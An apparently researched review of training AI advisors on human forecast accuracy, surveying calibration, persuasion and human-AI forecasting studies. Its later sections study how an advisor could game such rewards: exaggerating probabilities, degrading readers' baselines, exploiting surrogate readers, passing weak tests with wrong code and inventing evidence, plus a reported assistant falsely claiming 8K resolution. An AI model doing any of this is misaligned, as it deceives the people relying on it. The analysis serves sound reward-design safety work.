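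| Biographies | Claude | 39.9%, error 0.601 | 44.5%, error 0.301 | 46.8%, error 0.266 |

The comparison with the model trained for factual correctness exaggerates the improvement. That model's answers included no expressions of doubt, so the researchers counted its confidence as 100%, which makes its calibration error equal to the share of answers it got wrong. Almost any sensible hedging would produce a lower error. Comparing the results after the first stage with those after both stages shows the effect of rewarding the reader's forecast more clearly. With Claude reading 11,313 TriviaQA questions, the error fell from 0.166 to 0.108, far more than chance could explain. With people it fell from 0.163 to 0.116, but they read only about 1,000 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145) overlap a little. The gain among people is therefore likely, but its size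 is less certain.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence statements useful, so Band and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy. The stated confidences on TriviaQA covered a wide range, and the more confident answers were right more often.

Hedging can help even when the favoured answer is wrong. Hiram Percy Maxim invented the silencer, but the model trained for factual correctness confidently credited him with the Maxim machine gun. The model with both stages of training assigned 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to "the machine gun". This answer isn't very good, especially as the Maxim gun is a machine gun, but the reader can learn from it that the silencer is a serious possibility.

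All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the lower half of the table tests whether the skill carries over to other subjects. It does, but less well for subjects further from general trivia. On biomedical questions, the reader's confidence still differed from the actual accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

For the 500 biographies, Claude split each text into separate claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also converted words such as "likely" into percentages (75% in this case), using an older study of how people interpret them. Here the first stage alone beat the model trained for factual correctness, even on accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A reward based on a reader's forecast gives less credit for vague claims, because they give the reader little information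 to use in the forecast.

These results are from 2024 and come from a model that was small even then. GPT-4, given eight example summaries and no additional training, reached 80.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.119 on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. It is unclear how much the same training would add to a 2026 model.

### What the trivia experiment leaves open

The human readers were crowdworkers who saw the correct answer along with the question and the paragraph, so they did not really forecast anything. They reported the highest probability that the paragraph gave to any answer, and whether that answer was correct. Band and colleagues asked them to take the text literally. The team selected 15 of 117 candidates by testing them on unambiguous examples, and later dropped five whose readings had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The remaining workers' readings of confidence had a correlation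 of 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between one worker and another on a small sample. So Claude was an imperfect substitute for a person even for literal reading.

Someone who follows the news about the port would not ignore what they already know. If they put the chance of a strike at 70% and then read that it is 60%, they have to decide how far to trust the advisor. The improvement reward depends on that decision, but the instruction to ignore prior knowledge removes the decision from the experiment.

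Most of the trained model's confidence statements were plain percentages. Band and colleagues remark that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", which is true of such paragraphs because the reader only has to find the number and copy it. The model is close to the advisor that writes only "85%". The experiment is good evidence that training on a reader's score can make the numbers in a model's prose better calibrated, but much weaker evidence that people would learn anything from the reasons.

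Trivia also makes the reward less noisy than it would be for forecasts. The answer to the apple barrel question is fixed, so the model is uncertain only because of its own memory, whereas the outcome of a strike also depends on luck. Finally, the theory assumes that the paragraph does not affect the answer. This is true for trivia, but a widely read page about the dockworkers might change what the employers do.

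### Rewarding the right amount of trust

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained a model on how a listener would take its answers, but their model expressed confidence through tone, whereas Band and colleagues had mostly used numbers. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A listener model then decided whether to accept each answer, with the answer blanked out so that the listener had to judge by how confident the speaker sounded. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked equally high, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted. The training data consisted of about 14,000 comparisons based on this ranking.

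Five people then judged answers from the Mistral-7B model before and after it was trained. The analysis left out questions they already knew the answer to. They did not see the correct answers, so their task was more realistic than that of Band and colleagues' crowdworkers. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the model before training and 17 of 41 after. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The test was small, with about 80 questions per model, but the drop in wrong answers accepted is statistically significant.

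Accepting or rejecting an answer conveys less information than giving a probability. An advisor trained this way learns which side of a threshold to leave the listener on, and would have no reason to distinguish a 70% chance of a strike from a 95% one. It may also pick up odd habits, as when the trained model gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering, with 100% stated confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December.

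### Feedback after the outcome

Another option is to keep ratings but collect them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants to advise customers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the product details. Usually, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation. In *RLHS*, the customer first decides what to buy and learns whether the product meets the requirement before giving a rating. During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcome.

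When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell, and the assistant learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once participants knew what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second. Of the participants, 64% regretted their decision with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

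This is the clearest evidence so far, with real people, for judging advice by what happens after it. The mathematical argument behind it is that the simulated outcome must not depend on the advice. If the model that simulates the purchase isn't given the conversation, a lie told in the conversation can't improve the result. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulation would be a serious problem for forecasting. A product table settles whether a television has 8K resolution, but a model that simulates the dockworkers' decision in June is itself making a forecast, and the advisor would learn to agree with that forecast.

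### Explanations that help someone predict

Related work studies the explanations that AI systems give of their own behaviour. Here the task is to predict the system's answer to a new question, which researchers can obtain in seconds. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads a system's answer and explanation, then predicts how the system will answer an altered version of the question.

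*Self-CTRL* (2026) credits an explanation only for predictions that an outsider could not have made without it. When the researchers trained a model to behave as its explanations described, the model became more predictable in general. Outsiders who never saw an explanation went from 73.0% to 78.5% correct, which left less for the explanations to add. An advisor that taught its readers well could run into the same problem, because their forecasts without its advice would improve from month to month and its rewards would shrink.

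*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two trained Qwen models helped five other models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the Qwen models' behaviour. The explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because training had made the explanations specific and confident but often wrong. If advice about the world works similarly, a developer who trains an advisor with a small surrogate reader could see the reward rise while the advice gets worse for expert readers.

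### Advisors whose readers are models

In the most direct use of the idea since 2024, the advice goes to a language model rather than a person. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes small models that write advice for a larger one, which then does the task. The advisor's reward is the score that the larger model's work receives. Training the advisor requires no access to the larger model's internals, and because the advice is ordinary text, a developer can train an advisor with one model and then use it with another.

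*AdviSD* (2026) adds another training signal to the outcome reward. Its advisors achieved the best average score on a tool-use benchmark with both models they advised, ahead of advisors trained on outcomes alone. The experiment also included a model with no advisor and one with an untrained advisor, which separates the benefit of training from the benefit of having any advice.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) measures its advisor by "paired lift", the difference between a model's scores on the same input with and without advice. This is a form of the improvement reward, used here to evaluate the advisor rather than to train it. The advisor learns by imitating a teacher that has information the advisor won't have when it is used, which helps only if the advisor could have written the same advice from the task alone. That condition would be hard to meet in forecasting. A teacher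 that knows the dockworkers walked out can write very confident advice about a coming strike, and an advisor that imitates it would learn to write just as confidently without knowing the outcome.

None of these experiments asked anyone to forecast an event that was still unresolved, and as of October 2026 no published test appears to have trained an advisor on people's forecasts of such events. Developers who train models on real-world events reward the model for its own forecast. For that case, *AlphaBet* divides a forecaster's shortfall into information it failed to find and probabilities that don't fit the information it had. An advisor can also fall short if its information doesn't reach the reader. Band and colleagues kept this third loss small by letting readers copy percentages and telling them to ignore anything else they knew.

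## Does AI advice make human forecasters more accurate?

AI advice can make human forecasters more accurate, even when the advisor wasn't trained for that purpose. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people forecast real events with help from ordinary chatbots. The chatbots were not trained on the results, so the experiment tests how AI advice affects people's forecasts, but not whether rewarding advisors for improving those forecasts leads to better advice.

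### A good assistant, a bad one and six questions

On 21 November 2023, people recruited online predicted six quantities for December, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. After exclusions, 991 people remained. Each had to use a chatbot at least once. One group's chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, then among OpenAI's best models, told to reason like a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group's chatbot was the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group's chatbot was an older, much weaker model told not to make forecasts.

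The researchers took the distance between each person's forecast and the true value, trimmed the extremes, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors so they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the poor one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

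The last two columns of this table show how far each assistant's own forecast was from the truth when the researchers asked it directly.

| Question | Error, control group | Error, good assistant | Error, poor assistant | Good assistant alone | Poor assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
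| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

The bitcoin question distorts the averages. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power, but many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin in dollars. Users of the poor assistant made this mistake at most half as often as the others. Without this question, the improvements are 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one, and the difference is statistically significant. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. An earlier version of *AI-Augmented Predictions* gave slightly different figures, 23% for both assistants with the question, and 43% for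 the good assistant and 28% for the poor one without it.

Six questions are too few to say much about which assistant was better, and each had the lower error on three of them. Each beat the control group on five of the six, but if every question were a coin flip, an assistant would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The paper's p-values are far smaller because they are calculated with participants, not questions, as the sample. They show that the assistants changed people's accuracy on these six questions, but not that the same would happen on another six.

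The poor assistant's success is a problem for using human accuracy to measure advice quality. If a developer had rewarded each assistant for its users' improvement over the control group, the poor one would have received a slightly larger reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model, which could make people think harder.

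A simpler possibility is that either assistant could tell people roughly how big the answer should be. The poor assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46%, yet its users had the smallest error of any group. That makes sense if some people in the control group were wrong by a factor of ten or more, because a 46% error is small by comparison. On some questions, the groups' averages differed by up to a factor of a thousand before trimming. An advisor could earn a large reward on such questions without any forecasting skill.

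This is less of a problem when training compares pages with one another, because any benefit they all share cancels out. But the better page must still score higher on average, and six questions were too few to show whether it would.

The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the weak model could have made the control group's forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues think the assistants are unlikely to do harm compared with no AI, but they didn't test this. People predicted quantities rather than probabilities, so the experiment didn't directly measure any effect on Brier scores.

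### Skill, crowds and difficulty

Schoenegger and colleagues found that the better half of their forecasters improved as much with AI help as the other half, although the test that sorted them was short and too crude to identify real experts. Studies of office workers, programmers and call-centre staff have often found instead that AI helps the weakest performers most.

They also checked whether the assistants would damage the *wisdom of the crowd*, the tendency of a group's median forecast to beat most of its members. If everyone consults the same model, their mistakes may become more alike and stop cancelling out. Across all six questions, the medians were most accurate in the group with the poor assistant. Without the bitcoin question, the error of the median was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant had reduced the average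 person's error from 0.67 to 0.47 while nearly doubling the error of the median. The result is fragile, since dropping one question moved the poor assistant's group from most to least accurate, but a reward based on each reader's improvement would not reflect this kind of harm.

The planned analysis found no difference between easy and hard questions. Without the bitcoin question, the poor assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but only one hard question remained, the one about migrants.

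### Later experiments and an earlier competition

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. Nearly 300 executives and managers forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, and half of them consulted ChatGPT while the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. ChatGPT would have earned a negative improvement reward here, but everyone was forecasting the same stock over the same month, and the same optimism would have looked like good advice if the price had risen more.

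*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with more questions and fewer people. The 77 participants worked in teams of three but entered their own probabilities, on questions drawn from 30 live Polymarket markets. Some teams had one of four language models and the rest had none. The average Brier score, multiplied by 100, was 14.7 for people without AI and 5.5 for the models alone.

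Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. The nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, which is worse than the 25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Another nine, who questioned the model and reasoned back and forth with it, scored 3.8. The paper describes this last group as matching or exceeding the market, but the market scored 3.5, which is slightly better.

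Participants were sorted into groups after the fact, so the comparison can't show that their style of use caused the difference. Curious and intellectually humble people were more likely to be in the successful group. The average across the three groups, weighted by size, is about 13.6, so access to AI helped by only about one point overall. Team members also discussed the same ten questions with each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 77 people.

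*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for AI influence on forecasters outside an experiment. It compared shifts in predictions on Metaculus with the typical errors of language models and found no sign that those errors had spread to the forecasters. This is mildly reassuring about crowds, but Metaculus users are experienced and care about calibration, and the study did not randomly assign them to use AI or not.

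Before language models were good enough to advise forecasters, IARPA ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on geopolitical events, partly to test whether people forecast better when they see statistical models' predictions. Schoenegger and colleagues report that SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasts, beat its human-only baseline. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses competition data with 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 questions. That is many more questions than in the chatbot experiment, but the statistical models supplied only numbers and couldn't explain or discuss them.

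### Do people with AI beat the AI alone?

AI advice can make people's forecasts more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the AI's own. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

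People working with AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. On a bird identification task in the same experiment, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

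Most of that AI predated chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allow this comparison. People with AI again beat people alone, by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

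Crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants, so a developer who recruits them as readers when training an advisor may underestimate how much the advice would help professionals. Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. These are correlations across very different studies, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. Few of the studies are likely to concern forecasting, so they are only indirect evidence about it. Ming's pilot fits the pattern: people with AI averaged 13.6, and the AI alone averaged 5.5.

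### AI against human forecasters in late 2026

Whether a reader improves or worsens an AI's forecast depends partly on which of them is more accurate. In late 2026, the best AI systems forecast better than the general public and about as well as strong crowds. They are close to the best professionals but have not clearly surpassed them.

The most favourable results for AI come from past questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately and another agent resolves their disagreements. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster and 0.145 for the median member of the public. On a harder set built from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. Tests like these can overstate an AI's accuracy if the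 outcome leaks into its search results, which happened in an estimated 1.65% of them.

Live tests avoid that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems on its tournament leaderboard are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result calls for some caution because ForecastBench judges unresolved market questions against the human crowd's forecast, which systems could copy, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns about.

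Metaculus holds a tournament each season in which people and AI systems answer about 50 questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from the summer of 2026, people took the first two places in the spring and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, that AI ranked about 40th, while two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Luck has a large effect on rankings based on so few questions, so the essay calls the contest a "statistical dead heat".

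In May 2026, standard models without special software were approaching Metaculus's crowd forecast but were still well behind its professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten extrapolates the trend and adds a bonus for forecasting software. It projects that the best systems will score about 31 points in July, against 36 for the top professionals, and will match the professionals about six months later.

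Less expert people already forecast less accurately than the best language models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well managers, investors and language models predicted the results of live Kickstarter fundraising projects. The best models did markedly better than both groups, and the managers had the same information as the models.

People disagree about how much better than humans AI will become at forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, expert readers will remain about as accurate as their AI advisors. Most readers aren't experts, though, and AI already forecasts better than they do.

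### If the AI is better alone, why involve a person?

Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner could help a machine win from about 1994 to 2004, but people are now far weaker than the machines. If forecasting follows the same course, a reader who adjusts the AI's probability will usually make it less accurate. Scoring the AI by that reader's forecast would then add noise and expense.

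A weaker forecaster can still contribute information, but this doesn't require anyone to read advice. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when it happens. Let a be the stronger forecast (here the AI's), h the weaker one (here the person's) and y the outcome. The combined forecast is a + λ(h − a), where λ is the weight on the person. The best weight is

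λ = −E[(h − a)(a − y)] / E[(h − a)²],

where E stands for the average over many questions. The person helps only if their disagreement with the AI tends to point towards the outcome. Suppose the AI is typically 10 percentage points from the true probability and the person 20 points, with unrelated errors. The best weight on the person is then 20%, and it reduces the AI's expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.008. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero and the person adds nothing.

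Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea with the roles reversed, on 4,974 past questions where language models were the less accurate side. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the score of the markets, crowds and statistical models, but combining both sides' forecasts improved on the latter score by 3.35%. The benefit roughly halved, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, when the model saw the other forecast first. If people react similarly, a reader contributes most by making a baseline forecast before seeing the AI's, which a formula can then combine with it. Alur and colleagues also beat the market by combining their system's forecasts with market prices.

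The case for scoring an AI through a reader therefore can't rest on getting the most accurate number. A better argument is that people make the decisions. A shipping manager deciding whether to reroute cargo before the dockworkers' contract runs out can't use an excellent forecast they don't believe. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, two AI forecasters put the chance of a particular US–China treaty on AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, whose movement had put a lot of money into the idea, decided that such questions were probably beyond the AIs. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a number doesn't persuade people just because it comes from a good forecaster.

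This argument holds only if readers become more accurate with the advisor's full text than with just a probability from the AI. A developer could test this by giving some readers only the number and others the number with an explanation. None of the forecasting experiments above made this comparison. The comparison would also give the reward a stricter baseline, because an advisor that only passed on the number would earn nothing. The number should come from a separate model so that the advisor can't influence its own baseline.

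Another argument is that people can check explanations. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, with reasons and 212 sources. A reader can't verify the 7%, but can check the AI's claim that a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant fall in infections.

Checking improves the forecast only if readers correct more mistakes than they introduce. The people identifying birds did this, but those judging hotel reviews didn't. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 review linked them to larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that they help readers catch the AI's mistakes. Relying on readers to check the advice is also in tension with the original reason for using outcomes, which was to supervise advice that readers can't evaluate. Their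 checking becomes less useful as the AI gets further ahead of them.

Finally, much advice isn't a probability. The shipping manager may want to know which suppliers to call first, or what a strike would do to a contract. No forecast from the AI can replace such advice, and there may be no outcome to score it against. Finnveden hoped that forecasting could be used to find out what kinds of help work. This requires the advisor to learn something from forecasting besides how to get people to copy its number.

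One way to encourage that is to keep the AI from giving a number. Ming gave 30 other people a small model that withheld answers and asked questions. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. The nine or so who reasoned with the model scored 4.2. Almost everyone disliked the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10. Shu and colleagues' hints also helped people without giving a verdict. Neither experiment tested whether an advisor that learns to help on questions with known outcomes also gives better advice on questions whose outcomes are unknown.

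## Can an advisor raise the score while misleading the human?

An advisor can raise the score while misleading the reader, because the scoring rule is proper for the reader's forecast and not for the advisor's statement. The advisor's expected score is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true probability, and an accurate statement doesn't always lead the reader to that forecast.

### Exaggeration

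Suppose a strike has a true chance of 70%, and a reader who starts at 40% only half trusts the advisor, so moves halfway towards any figure it gives. An honest "70%" moves the reader to 55%, for an expected gain of 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.0675. A false "100%" moves the reader to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.09. If the reader instead accepts the advisor's figure outright, the expected gain is 0.09 for the honest "70%" and zero for the false "100%".

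More generally, if the reader starts at q₀ and moves a fraction w of the way to the stated figure, the most profitable figure is

q₀ + (p − q₀)/w,

as long as this lies between 0% and 100%. Unless the reader already has the right answer, it equals the true probability p only when w is 1. For the half-trusting reader, it is twice as far from the starting point as the truth is, so it soon reaches the end of the scale. Any event with a true chance of 70% or more gets "100%", and any event at 20% or below gets "0%". The page then sounds the same for a 70% strike as for a 95% one, and the reader stops at 70% both times.

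In the original example, the half-trusting reader ends up with the right forecast. The false statement harms people who take it literally, such as a colleague who receives the page without knowing to discount it. The exaggeration may also grow over time, because readers who notice that three in ten "certain" events fail to happen will trust the advisor less, and the advisor will then be rewarded for exaggerating even more.

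In most audiences, some readers move further toward the advisor's view than others. Suppose half move halfway and the other half move all the way, and the advisor has to write one page for everyone.

| Advisor's figure | Half-trusting reader ends at | Gain | Fully trusting reader ends at | Gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 55% | 0.0675 | 70% | 0.0900 | 0.0788 |
| 76% | 58% | 0.0756 | 76% | 0.0864 | 0.0810 |
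| 100% | 70% | 0.0900 | 100% | 0 | 0.0450 |

The best single figure is 76%, so the trusting readers limit the exaggeration, but their own forecasts become slightly worse. An advisor that could tell its readers apart would score higher by giving the sceptics "100%" and the others "70%". Every forecast would then be right, but the advisor would be contradicting itself. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests a law against AI systems that systematically make contradictory statements to different audiences. A developer can get much of the same protection by requiring a single page for all readers.

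Another remedy is to make the advisor publish its own probability and to score that too, which reduces exaggeration but doesn't remove it. If the published figure's Brier score counts as much as the reader's, the effect is the same as adding one fully trusting reader, so the advisor's best figure for the half-trusting reader falls from 100% to 76%. If it counts four times as much, the best figure is still about 72%.

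A cleaner design gets the probability from a separate forecaster, rewarded only for its own accuracy, and lets the advisor write the text around it. The advisor could still exaggerate in words, but the developer could check the words against the number. To do this, the developer could show the text without the number to people who read it literally, as Band and colleagues' crowdworkers did, and see whether it sounds more certain than the forecast. A public record also helps, because exaggeration raises the advisor's score only when readers discount what they read, and readers have less reason to discount it if they can see that the 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time.

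### Worse baselines and easier questions

Because the improvement reward is larger when the reader starts out more wrong, an advisor could gain by making the reader's first forecast worse. Misleading the reader on one scored page and correcting the mistake on the next gains nothing extra. If the true chance is 70%, moving the reader from 40% to 20% lowers the advisor's score by 0.16, and moving them from 20% to 70% raises it by 0.25. The total is 0.09, the same as for a single honest page. But this protection requires the reader to make the first forecast before any contact with the advisor. If they chat beforehand, the advisor can make that forecast worse without losing any score. The same can happen when what the advisor says about one port affects the reader's first guess about another. Over months of use, the advisor could even gain by teaching its readers as little as possible.

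A developer can avoid this by taking the baseline from people who have never used the advisor, or by dropping the baseline and rewarding the advised forecast alone. Rewarding each page only for its own question also helps. Davidson argues that an AI persuader trained to maximise its reward in the current exchange has no reason to sacrifice it for a later advantage. He assumes that the system pursues the reward as designed, which developers can't take for granted.

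The choice of questions creates a similar incentive. Moving a reader from 50% to the true probability of 2% earns 0.23, about ninety times as much as moving an experienced analyst from 65% to the true 70%. An advisor that can suggest what to forecast next will score best by steering people towards subjects they know nothing about, whether or not the answers matter to them. Even when the questions are fixed, an advisor that writes one page about ten of them will tend to focus on those where the forecast is easiest to improve.

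The developer should therefore draw up the list of questions in advance, choose from it at random and count any question the advisor skips as a gain of zero. Weighting the questions by how much they matter to the reader's decisions would also help. The shipping manager may care far more about a 5-point correction on the strike than about a 50-point correction on an election in a country where the company does no business.

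### Exploiting a surrogate reader

If a surrogate reader replaces people during training, the advisor may learn to exploit the surrogate's quirks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the general problem. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training models on people's judgements.) The paper distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person thinks it is correct, and whether the automatic surrogate used in training accepts it. Training increases how often the surrogate accepts answers, and developers hope that correctness and human approval will increase too.

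In one experiment, a model wrote computer programs. A pilot study had shown that people checked such programs with about two simple tests each, so the model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest available tests. After training, some of its incorrect programs also passed all the tests that people wrote themselves, although the model had never seen those tests. The code also became harder to read, which made people more dependent on their tests. One of these incorrect programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the same model's program before training passed 58.3%.

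Here, what the model learned from the substitute also worked on people. An advisor trained with a surrogate reader may also learn wording that works only on the surrogate, if the surrogate can get the right probability from text that means nothing to a person. Scoring against outcomes doesn't prevent this, since the surrogate's forecast is correct.

The most direct remedy is for the developer to regularly have new readers make forecasts from the advisor's latest pages, and to retrain the surrogate on those forecasts. If the surrogate's score keeps rising while the people's score doesn't, the developer should stop training the advisor. The developer can also build several surrogates from different models and reward the advisor for the worst score among them, which makes it harder for the advisor to exploit the quirks of any one.

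### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues' other experiment used questions about long passages of text. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers trained one version of the model on a reward that imitated people's verdicts on these arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers.

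| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. These were small 2023 models with seven billion parameters, but the setting resembles paid forecasting because the readers had a financial incentive to be right. When the model misled them about the passages, it often invented evidence or chose it selectively. Both versions invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing.

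Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for answers that were actually correct. Its answers improved, and it misled people far less. But it wasn't rewarded for good explanations, and its arguments on the passage questions were so unconvincing that people often chose "not sure". On the programming task, people became more confident and better calibrated. The comparison used only 160 of the questions, but it is directly relevant to the improvement reward, which depends on the reader as well as the truth and so gives the advisor a reason to be convincing. The advisor would get the same reward for moving a sceptic from 40% to the true 70% with an invented memo from the union as with a real contract.

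Sceptical readers may make this worse, just as they increase the gain from exaggerating. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a model played the prosecutor in historical London trials and tried to convince a second model, playing a juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The smaller of the two main models invented evidence in 73% of its games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against a stubborn one. The juror was a model and the reward didn't depend on the truth, so this is only an analogy to an advisor scored on outcomes.

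The same experiments tested several remedies. Telling the model which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The model also learned to recognise claims it had made up almost perfectly, but it used forbidden tactics just as often. Deducting 0.3 points from the reward for each forbidden tactic was the most effective single change and cut their number by more than half. The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, and it left the model less persuasive than training without it did. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved the trade-off.

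A developer could add a similar penalty to the improvement reward for any factual claim that an independent checker can't support. Detecting lies wouldn't catch all the invented evidence, because, as training went on, the models increasingly misidentified it as real.

The best recent evidence with human audiences comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people recruited online. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them, and competed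 for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment on donations from a £1 bonus, the AI raised an extra 21p per person for charity, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

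People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, so these are only correlations, but they are discouraging for any scheme that relies on readers to notice bad evidence.

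An earlier study with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that about 81% of the AI systems' claims were accurate, but that the changes that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For instance, telling the most persuasive models to use plenty of information lowered the share of their claims that were true.

Neither study asked for forecasts. Opinions about policy can't be scored against an outcome, and nobody lost money by being persuaded of something false. People who expect to be scored may read more carefully. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading wouldn't protect an improvement reward, because the reader enters the advised forecast right after reading the page.

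If longer pages are more persuasive regardless of accuracy, a strict limit on page length is an easy precaution. It gives the reader fewer claims to check and more time for each.

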